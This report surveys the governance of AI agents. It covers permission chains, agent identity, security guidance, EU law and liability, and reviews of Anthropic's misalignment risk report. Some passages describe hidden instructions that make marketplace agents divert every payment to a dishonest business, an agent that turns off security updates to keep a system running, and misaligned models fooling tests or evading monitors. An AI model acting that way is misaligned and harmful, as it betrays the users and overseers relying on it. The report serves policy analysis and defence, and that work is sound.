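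Cascades are harder to stop when the agents share a model. Suppose five fraud-checking agents each miss 10% of forgeries. All five would miss the same forgery only 0.001% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 10% of the time if they used the same model and had exactly the same blind spots. Their agreement would then make the forged document look safer than it is. Two firms may use the same model without realising it, and each may wrongly treat the other's agent as an independent check.

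### Three deployment contexts

The World Economic Forum sorts deployments into three levels according to the boundaries that agents cross:

1. At level 1, all the agents belong to one organisation and use its systems. The furniture maker's stock agent might ask its invoice agent whether a delivery has arrived. The company can rely on its own access controls.
2. At level 2, agents from several organisations meet on one platform. The furniture maker's buying agent might negotiate with a timber merchant's sales agent on an online marketplace. The two companies may know nothing about each other, but both rely on the marketplace to enforce its rules.
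3. At level 3, agents interact across organisations and platforms with no central authority. The same two agents might find each other over the open internet, and each company would have to verify the other's agent for itself.

The levels show which controls a company loses. At level 2 it can no longer inspect every agent, and at level 3 it also has no platform operator to remove a dishonest one. IMDA warns that outcomes become harder to test and predict when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't see inside the other system. MSD's rule of keeping vendors' agents inside their own software avoids much of this difficulty.

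A deployment can also move up a level without anyone deciding to move it. If an employee connects the stock agent to a supplier's service, a level 1 system now crosses a company boundary. Under the playbook, the agent's authorisation profile should therefore list every Model Context Protocol connection, with its scope and the conditions for revoking it. The list will still miss some interactions, because an agent that only sends email may be corresponding with another company's agent, and both companies may be unaware of it.

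### Why authority doesn't add up along a chain

Agents often call on other agents for help. Suppose a coordinating agent may refund up to €100, and it calls a payments agent that may refund up to €500 and close accounts. The World Economic Forum's rule is that the payments agent may do only what both agents have permission to do:

| Action | Coordinating agent | Payments agent | Payments agent, when the coordinating agent calls it |
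|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Up to €100 | Up to €500 | Up to €100 |
| Close an account | No | Yes | No |

If the agents in a chain have permissions P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₖ, the last agent may do only what is in the intersection, P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ. For spending, the lowest limit in the chain applies. Adding another agent can reduce the authority but never increase it.

Without this rule, an attacker who tricked the coordinating agent could use it to close accounts through the payments agent. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of a program with less.

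Under IMDA's rule of thumb, the permissions of the person behind the request can lower the limit further. If the coordinating agent works for a clerk who can only approve refunds of up to €60, the limit for the whole chain should be €60.

The rule is sound but easy to implement badly. The coordinating agent could request five refunds of €100, just as the invoice agent split a bill, so the total needs a limit too. If the coordinating agent passes its request through a third agent with a €300 limit, the payments agent will allow €300 if it checks only the agent that called it directly. The request therefore has to include the full chain of callers, in a form that none of the agents can alter.

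This rule is also in tension with least privilege. Companies often split work among agents so that each one needs only a few permissions, but the rule requires the coordinating agent to hold every permission that its helpers use on its behalf. That could make it the most powerful agent in the system and the best target for an attacker. One solution is to authorise the coordinating agent to request refunds of up to €100 without giving it a payment tool. It can then make refunds only through the payments agent, which applies its own checks.

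### How would an agent identify a stranger?

Checking a chain of permissions requires knowing which agent is making a request and who gave it authority. Inside one company, the existing access system can usually provide this information. Proposals for providing it between agents with no prior relationship are much less mature.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. An identifier could link an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer, and might need to be visible to other agents as well as to people.

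Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest plan in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare training a model to behave well with teaching people to drive, and argue that roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. The equivalent shared infrastructure for agents would attribute actions to someone, shape how agents interact, and help to detect and undo harm.

Attribution can be divided into three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Certification backs up claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one running copy of the agent and links to this information. Each copy needs its own ID because two copies of the same agent can have different users and permissions.

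An agent can be bound to its owner without making the owner's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, for example for a court case. This would protect the owner's privacy while making it harder for one person to pose as many independent customers.

Other proposals fill in more of the machinery:

- A registry lists agents and their details so that others can find and check them. The proposed Agent Name Service would help agents discover one another across organisations.
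- A delegated credential is a digital token showing that a person or company has given an agent a particular power, usually for a limited time. Developers are adding OAuth, an established standard for granting software limited access to an account, to the Model Context Protocol.
- An agent passport would carry claims about an agent's identity, its permissions and its compliance with a country's rules, in a form that another company's software could verify.

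For the timber purchase, the buying agent would present its passport. The merchant's system would check the claims against a registry, then confirm that the furniture maker had issued the credential and hadn't withdrawn it. These checks would stop an impostor from placing orders in the furniture maker's name. An attacker could still manipulate the real buying agent into placing a bad order, because the agent's passport would remain valid.

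Registries already exist on individual platforms. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a paper about the Agentverse platform, reports that over 36,000 agents were registered there in March 2026. That figure doesn't show how many were active or how carefully anyone had checked them. An agent registered on one platform may also be unknown on another.

Adoption is the main obstacle to agent IDs. Chan and colleagues point out that the IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for supervising an agent or undoing its actions help even the first company that installs them. In early 2025 they found nothing comparable to the logins people use for authenticating agents to each other. A small company would therefore do better to start with its own controls and adopt agent IDs once its suppliers accept them.

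The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in the early stages of work on part of the problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, sets out a possible project. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST would build a laboratory demonstration from commercially available technology and publish a practical guide based on it. The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST scheduled a talk on the feedback and its next steps for 10 November 2026 (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

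The guide would not be a binding standard. The proposed demonstration also concerns agents in enterprise settings, so it will probably help most at level 1, where companies already have identity systems to build on.

### An experiment with a market of agents

A market of agents can work badly even if every agent is correctly identified and stays within its permissions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a simulated market built at Microsoft. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers wanted either Mexican food or building work, and the agents could search, send messages, make offers and pay. All the data was synthetic, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

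Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as the value to the customer minus the price. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and they set that value at twice the average price of the items. A meal with an average price of $20 was therefore worth $40. A customer who paid $18 for it gained $22, but would have lost the $18 if the restaurant had lacked the parking they asked for.

When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could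 see.

Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but the gap was smaller in some cases. In the building market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good. But if agents do this in a real market, a business gains more by answering a second sooner than by cutting its prices. A test with one seller at a time would not reveal this problem, because the agent would have no later offer to ignore.

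The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. An honest company whose own agent resists such tricks may still lose sales to a competitor that manipulates customers' agents.

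These models are now out of date, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulated market was also static, so businesses couldn't build a reputation and customers couldn't learn from a bad purchase. The experiment is better evidence that such faults can arise than of how common they are today.

It also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on better models. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them to the customer's agent together, in random order, which would remove the reward for speed. The operator of a level 2 platform could impose this rule now, but at level 3 nobody could.

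### Whose rules prevail?

No framework yet settles whose rules prevail when two organisations' agents disagree. The World Economic Forum gives the example of a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent with different limits or approval rules, but says its playbook defines no universal way to resolve the conflict. IMDA's framework doesn't provide one either. Reid and colleagues limit their analysis to agents under one organisation's control and leave other cases to future work.

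Suppose the furniture maker requires a manager's approval for timber orders above £5,000, but its buying agent accepts a £7,000 offer without it. Under the timber merchant's rules, an accepted offer is final, so the merchant's agent immediately has the wood cut to size. The furniture maker's records show an unauthorised order, while the merchant's show a completed sale. Both records are accurate, but they don't settle who should pay for the wood.

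If the merchant's agent had known about the furniture maker's £5,000 limit, applying the stricter rule, as in a chain of agents within one company, would have prevented the sale. But the furniture maker has reason to keep the limit secret, because a seller who knows it may raise a £4,000 quote to £4,900. A credential could confirm that the furniture maker's agent is allowed to accept this order without revealing the limit. Both companies would need to use the same system, and the merchant would have to agree to check the credential before cutting the wood.

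Undoing the order is no easier. Chan and colleagues propose ways to reverse agents' actions, but they treat when to do so as a separate question. Software can cancel a payment, but it can't restore timber that has already been cut or decide which company should bear the loss.

For now, companies can settle the most important points in a contract before their agents start trading. The furniture maker and the merchant could agree that no order above £5,000 is final until a named person at each company confirms it. This is practical for regular suppliers, but it loses much of the benefit of letting an agent trade with unfamiliar companies.

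## How do security guidance and law treat agents differently?

A contract can settle who pays when a buying agent places a bad timber order, but it doesn't stop an attacker from taking over the agent, and it usually gives no rights to people outside the deal. Security agencies focus on how much damage an agent could do if someone hijacked it or it malfunctioned, while lawmakers focus on the people it affects and who has to answer to them. An agent that screens job applicants could meet one standard and fail the other.

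### The six cyber agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026) with five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

The agencies describe five categories of risk. The examples here are shortened versions of theirs.

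| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's access |
| Design and configuration | The set-up leaves gaps | A support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so it keeps relying on an approval that should have lapsed |
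| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates, because they require restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass an unclear task back and forth until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the mistake |

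The categories overlap. In the procurement example, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look normal and the privilege problem is also an accountability problem.

Many of the recommended controls are standard security practice because the agencies want organisations to protect agents within their existing security programmes. Others are specific to agents. Software should check an agent's permission at every request, and the agent should be unable to edit its own logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

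The low-risk rule is hard to apply because the agencies don't specify where low risk ends, although they tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also acknowledge that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and they give extensive advice on high-stakes actions, which the rule, applied strictly, would forbid. The rule is probably best read as advice to start with low-risk work, with the other controls meant for organisations that go further.

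The Australian agency has since gone further, issuing advice in July on using agents for cyber defence, which is sensitive work. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the agency wants autonomy to increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

### Containing damage or earning trust

The World Economic Forum's promotion gates give an agent more authority as evidence of good performance accumulates. The six agencies put much less weight on such evidence. They warn that security tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and capture only part of real conditions. They say these weaknesses make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until evaluation methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

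Under the illustrative promotion gate, the furniture maker's invoice agent could pay up to £2,000 without approval after making 1,000 correct recommendations. If the company followed the agencies' guidance, it would first ask whether it could recover the money after a mistake. It might hold every payment for 24 hours before the bank sends it, to give staff time to cancel payment of a forged invoice. Suppliers would wait a day longer, but the protection wouldn't depend on whether the 1,000 test invoices resembled the next one.

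The two approaches still have a lot in common. The agencies recommend increasing access in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope or roll it back, much like a promotion gate. Like the Forum and IMDA, they want least privilege, isolation and human approval for high-impact actions. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process altogether. The Forum's test for automation doesn't go that far, and a company could save itself some trouble by considering these alternatives first.

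The Forum and the agencies disagree mainly over how much authority an agent can earn. The Forum sets no upper limit if the evidence is good enough and the risk owner agrees, whereas the agencies set one for now. The weaknesses of current tests support the agencies' position where an action is irreversible. But the agencies don't describe what a mature evaluation method would look like, so an organisation can't tell when to lift the limit. It could reasonably let agents earn more authority by passing tests for work it can undo, and keep fixed limits on everything else, however well the agent scores.

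The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person join them only when the stakes are high. This recommendation is weaker than their others because agents built on the same model may all approve the same forged document, as the fraud-checking example in the previous section showed.

### NIST's standards programme

The US standards body, NIST, is trying to make agents easier to adopt as well as safer. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched on 17 February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative's stated aims also include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Its planned guidelines are voluntary.

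So far, NIST has mostly published groundwork. NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, describes how people share their passwords with agents, so an outside service can't tell whether the person or the agent placed an order. It also warns that too many approval requests lead to "consent fatigue". An agent that asks its user for help can make things worse if it asks for a password. Like IMDA, NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and short-lived access, and existing standards can already support much of this.

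Later titles use "super intelligence" or "SI" for the same technology, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use those terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as significant action that an agent took without instructions from its operator or an attacker. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an agent leak data, the leak may be a cyber security incident but isn't primarily a control incident. This distinction helps investigators because a hijacked agent needs different repairs from one that exceeds its limits unprompted. But a deployer that reported only control incidents would omit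 many of the attacks that matter most to it.

NIST also released a report in November on an AI incident workshop that drew more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists open questions, including how to divide responsibility among model developers, deployers and users.

The documents that would give deployers detailed instructions are further behind:

- A classification of attacks on agents, with ways to reduce them, is a public draft. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December.
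- The identity project has no settled scope. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offers a summary of the comments on February's concept paper, but NIST is still deciding whether to build a demonstration or produce something else.
- NIST also plans "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI. As of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered an outline for predictive AI and nothing yet for agents. NIST (2026) put agents last of the five volumes in its planned release order, and expected to finish the series in 2027.

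A company deploying an agent today will therefore get more practical help from the six agencies than from NIST, though NIST may eventually have more influence on the products the company can buy.

### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents, so both sets of rules can apply to the same product.

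The rules on general-purpose models bind the models' developers. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess and manage that risk, including the risk from the model's use in agents. The model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive in that designation.

The Act's rules on high-risk uses bind the providers and deployers of finished systems. An agent's category depends on how an organisation uses it and on the possible effect on people's safety or rights, as the law firm CMS points out. The results are very different from those of the World Economic Forum's or IMDA's method. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but not paying suppliers. A simple program that only ranks CVs is therefore normally high-risk, while the furniture maker's invoice agent isn't, however much money it can pay out.

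The Act's approach makes sense if its purpose is to protect people who have little say in decisions about them. But a company that measured risk only by the Act's categories would miss much of what can go wrong with an agent. A company that used only security criteria would also miss risks the Act covers. The CV program, for example, might look harmless to a security team because it has no tools.

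An amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The Act already bans AI that manipulates people in harmful ways or exploits their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

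A company that buys a model that complies with the EU AI Act still has its own duties under the Act. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of an agent that pays a refund in seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. The Act may also treat a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system, with heavier duties, if it adapts a general-purpose office agent to screen job applicants.

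### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
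- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could be enough if that person can understand the system and intervene in time. A separate article requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement is close to what Passi and Singh recommended, and it is stricter than merely naming someone as accountable. But the evidence on approvals suggests that supervisors who meet it can still easily miss errors.

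Most of these provisions in the Act predate capable agents. A system that scores loan applications leaves an unfinished list of scores when it is stopped, but an agent stopped halfway through a purchase may leave a customer charged for something that nobody has ordered from the warehouse. It is hard to say what a safe state would be in that case.

### The Future Society's criticisms

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has studied how the EU AI Act treats agents since before the first duties for model developers began. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presented the group's early analysis, which treated an agent as a general-purpose model with added software. On that view, the Act already regulates both the model and the assembled agent, and the main task was to decide which measures each company in the supply chain should take.

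By 2026 the organisation's researchers were more critical. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue that the Act covers agents in principle but in practice falls short in five areas.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform accurately, but accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and reasonable people would allocate it differently. The objection is a good one, but parts of the job do have right answers, such as whether the agent read an applicant's income correctly, and a provider can test those.

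On misuse, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act puts most of the burden on model developers, and that its list of attacks on high-risk systems includes data poisoning but not prompt injection. The second objection seems overstated, because the Act also lists inputs designed to make a model err, and a hidden instruction in a web page fits that description fairly well. It would still help for a technical standard to mention prompt injection explicitly.

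The point about privacy is stronger. The Act's rules on data suit a system whose developers collect and check the data before releasing the product. An agent keeps collecting information as it works, so there is no single moment when someone can check all of it. The agent may also combine a user's emails, diary and bank records for a purpose nobody had in mind at the start.

They also argue that the Act does too little about unequal access to agents and agents' unfair decisions. The Act doesn't require most private employers to assess effects on fundamental rights, and companies that must do so can treat the assessment as an occasional exercise even if the agent's behaviour changes. On oversight, they object that halting an agent is harder than a stop button implies, and that the Act emphasises human attention too much when agents acting at high speed need automatic logging and anomaly detection.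 The Act does require logging for high-risk systems, so the gap is more in detecting anomalies and undoing what the agent has done.

The European Commission is more confident that the existing definitions work, but it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating their safety and security. The Commission has answered whether the Act covers agents, but not Gardhouse and Oueslati's narrower question of how a provider would prove that it complies.

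They want technical standards that explicitly cover agents, ideally before the high-risk duties start, and guidance for model developers from the Commission's AI Office. The delay to December 2027 makes this more achievable, but it also leaves job applicants without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

Interactions between different companies' agents are a further gap. A code of practice for model developers recognises that harm can arise between agents when no single output is harmful, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on how to address this. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* focuses on the same cases, in which agents from different providers or organisations interact. The Act assigns duties to the provider and deployer of each system, but, as the timber order showed, two companies can each follow their own rules and still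 end up with a loss.

### Data protection

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that, besides the AI Act, providers of agents also have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Most of these duties don't depend on whether the AI Act classes an agent as high-risk.

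The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must usually let the person ask for human review and contest the result. Britain relaxed its version of this rule in 2025 but kept the right to human review.

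Having a person make the final decision may not avoid the restriction on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's score for a job applicant if recruiters almost always follow it.

The British and Spanish data-protection regulators both published papers on agents in early 2026. Both regulators say that an organisation remains responsible for personal data when an agent handles it. This responsibility is harder to manage when the agent chooses its own steps, because the organisation has to state in advance why it is using someone's data but may not know which data the agent will open. Least privilege helps with this as well as with security, because it limits the data the agent can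 reach.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

An agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't order it to pay. Claimants usually pursue the organisation that used the agent, which may then try to recover the money from the agent's supplier.

The best-known decision concerns an Air Canada chatbot that told Jake Moffatt he could request a discount for bereaved travellers after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, it would be odd to hold a company liable for false information from its software but not for actions the software takes.

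A Singapore case is closer to a situation where agents trade with each other. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the trading firm B2C2 sued. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had breached its contract by cancelling them. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software to decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake.

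That approach worked because the programs followed fixed rules. Nobody writes out a language model's bargaining decisions in advance, so a court would have to consider something else, perhaps the instructions and limits the company gave its agent. By this reasoning, the furniture maker might well have to honour the £7,000 timber order. Its internal approval rule would be a weak defence if the merchant had no reason to know about it.

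Suppliers may face more claims under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it won't help a business that has paid a forged invoice.

### One recruitment agent under each regime

Suppose an engineering company in Dublin gets 400 applications for a job. It uses an agent bought from a software supplier to read the CVs, email applicants with questions, score them, invite the top 20 to interview and reject the other 380. The table lists the main requirements in each regime.

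| Regime | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | Probably no agent at all, because CVs are sensitive. Otherwise, minimal access, filters for hidden instructions, protected logs, and human approval before rejections | Voluntary |
| NIST | An identity and short-lived credentials for the agent, instead of a recruiter's login | Voluntary; detailed controls for agents not yet available |
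| AI Act: supplier | Risk management, checks on data for bias, technical documentation, logging, accuracy and security, a design that allows oversight, and an assessment of compliance before sale | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: employer | Trained supervisors with authority, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months, and notice to applicants that the company uses a high-risk system | From 2 December 2027 |
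| AI Act: transparency | A design that makes clear to applicants that they are corresponding with AI | In force |
| GDPR | A lawful reason for using the data, an assessment of the risks to applicants, no more data than necessary, and limits on fully automated rejections | In force |
| Equality law | No unlawful discrimination, whoever or whatever made the decision | In force |

The Dublin company's product fits awkwardly into NIST's categories because it is both a CV screening tool and an agent. Digital Health Insights, a health technology news site, reports that NIST's overlay plan gives CV screening as an example of predictive AI, while agents have their own overlays. The overlays for agents are due last.

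Security tests and equality law also address different failures. Suppose 240 of the applicants are men and 160 are women, and the agent invites 16 men (6.7%) and 4 women (2.5%). The agent has used only its permitted tools and leaked nothing, so a security team would find no fault. The gap could still be evidence of discrimination, but one job isn't enough to be sure, because a random choice of 20 applicants would include four or fewer women about one time in 20. If the same gap appeared over ten such jobs, chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

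To run this check, the company has to know applicants' sex, and it would need their ethnicity to look for racial bias. It should keep that information from the agent, which doesn't need it for scoring. Hiding it may not be enough, because some AI recruitment tools have inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, as Britain's data-protection regulator found when it audited suppliers in 2024.

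The regimes agree most closely on human review, but adding a "confirm" button would not satisfy any of them. A recruiter who approves 380 rejections in an hour has less than ten seconds for each. That probably isn't meaningful review under the GDPR, and it would catch few errors. At three minutes each, the same work would take 19 hours. The company could reduce that time by having the agent sort applications by the stated requirements, such as an engineering licence, and leaving the close decisions to people.

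The stop button has a similar limitation. If the agent sends five rejection emails a second, it will send all 380 in 76 seconds. Holding the emails in a queue until the next morning gives the supervisor time to act and is the kind of reversibility the six agencies recommend.

Record-keeping and privacy requirements can conflict. Investigators want complete logs, and the AI Act will require the company to keep them for at least six months, but the GDPR forbids it to keep personal data longer than necessary. The company can store CVs separately from the logs and delete them sooner, but it should keep enough information to explain a rejection if an applicant contests it. Private certification may help the company choose a supplier, but it wouldn't settle whether a particular rejection was lawful.

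A rejected applicant would normally bring a claim against the employer, but the supplier might also be liable. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case over applicant screening to proceed against Workday, which supplied the software to employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent" in the ordinary legal sense, meaning a party to whom they had delegated part of their hiring. The ruling didn't decide whether the software had discriminated, but it gives suppliers a reason to test for bias themselves and the Dublin company a reason to ask for the results before it signs the contract.

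## What do developers' policies, certification and limits on autonomy offer instead?

The Dublin company can ask its supplier for bias tests, but neither of them can easily find out whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon or would work against the people supervising it. The model's developer is better placed to find out, and the largest developers have policies for responding if they find either risk. Other proposals rely on risk managers, on auditors and insurers, or on a rule against building the most autonomous agents.

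### Developers' safety policies

A developer's safety policy sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them, and what safeguards it adds if a model has them. Anthropic sets thresholds for automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons, among other capabilities. OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit laws in California and the EU, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

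These policies can protect people whom no deployer's framework covers. A safeguard in the model applies to every company that uses it, including a small shop that couldn't have tested for the danger. A policy can also apply while the developer is still using the model in-house, before any deployer has an agent to classify or authorise. But a model well below every threshold can still pay a forged invoice, so the furniture maker needs its payment limits whether or not the developer has a policy.

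OpenAI's early thinking about agents was closer to the deployment frameworks. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al., 2023) proposed baseline responsibilities for the parties that build, deploy and use agents. Its seven practices were to check that an agent suits the task, limit the actions it can take, set sensible default behaviours, make its reasoning legible, monitor it automatically, make its actions attributable to someone, and keep it interruptible. None of this depends on a model crossing a capability threshold, and nearly all of it reappears in the World Economic Forum's and IMDA's guidance.

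The problem with the thresholds is that the developer sets them, decides whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

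Amodei has a point, because the tests behind a threshold go out of date. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have "saturated", meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. Binding a company to a test like that would make no sense. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise to stop if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive.

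### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published the 186-page report in August 2026. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

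Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and "pervasive" rather than limited to certain contexts. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model does have pervasive misalignment.

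Some made-up numbers show how much depends on these phrases. If there is a 5% chance of such misalignment and safeguards would stop 60% of the resulting catastrophes, the remaining risk is 5% × 40% = 2%. With a 1% chance, it is 0.4%. The two claims aren't independent either, because a model that can fool the behavioural tests may also be good at evading monitors. If safeguards stopped only 20% of the catastrophes such a model would otherwise cause, the 2% would become 4%. (All this assumes that the misaligned model would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it.)

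METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

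So METR accepted the rating but not most of the reasons for it. If better safeguards had made the risk low, they might keep it low as capabilities grew, but limited capability becomes a weaker reason with each new release. An earlier review also relied partly on evidence that isn't available before a model's release. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6's misalignment was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

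Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outside reader of the published report could have overestimated it.

Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing, and the changes before publication were minor. In November METR had much more access to company data, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers.

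That work also led to a disagreement over whether Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that they plausibly had, although it also found that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Much of the evidence is secret, so readers can't tell whether METR or Anthropic was right.

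Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgement and rival companies can copy methods that work. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is probably unavoidable, but publishing more evidence still seems a better aim than getting more reviewers to approve.

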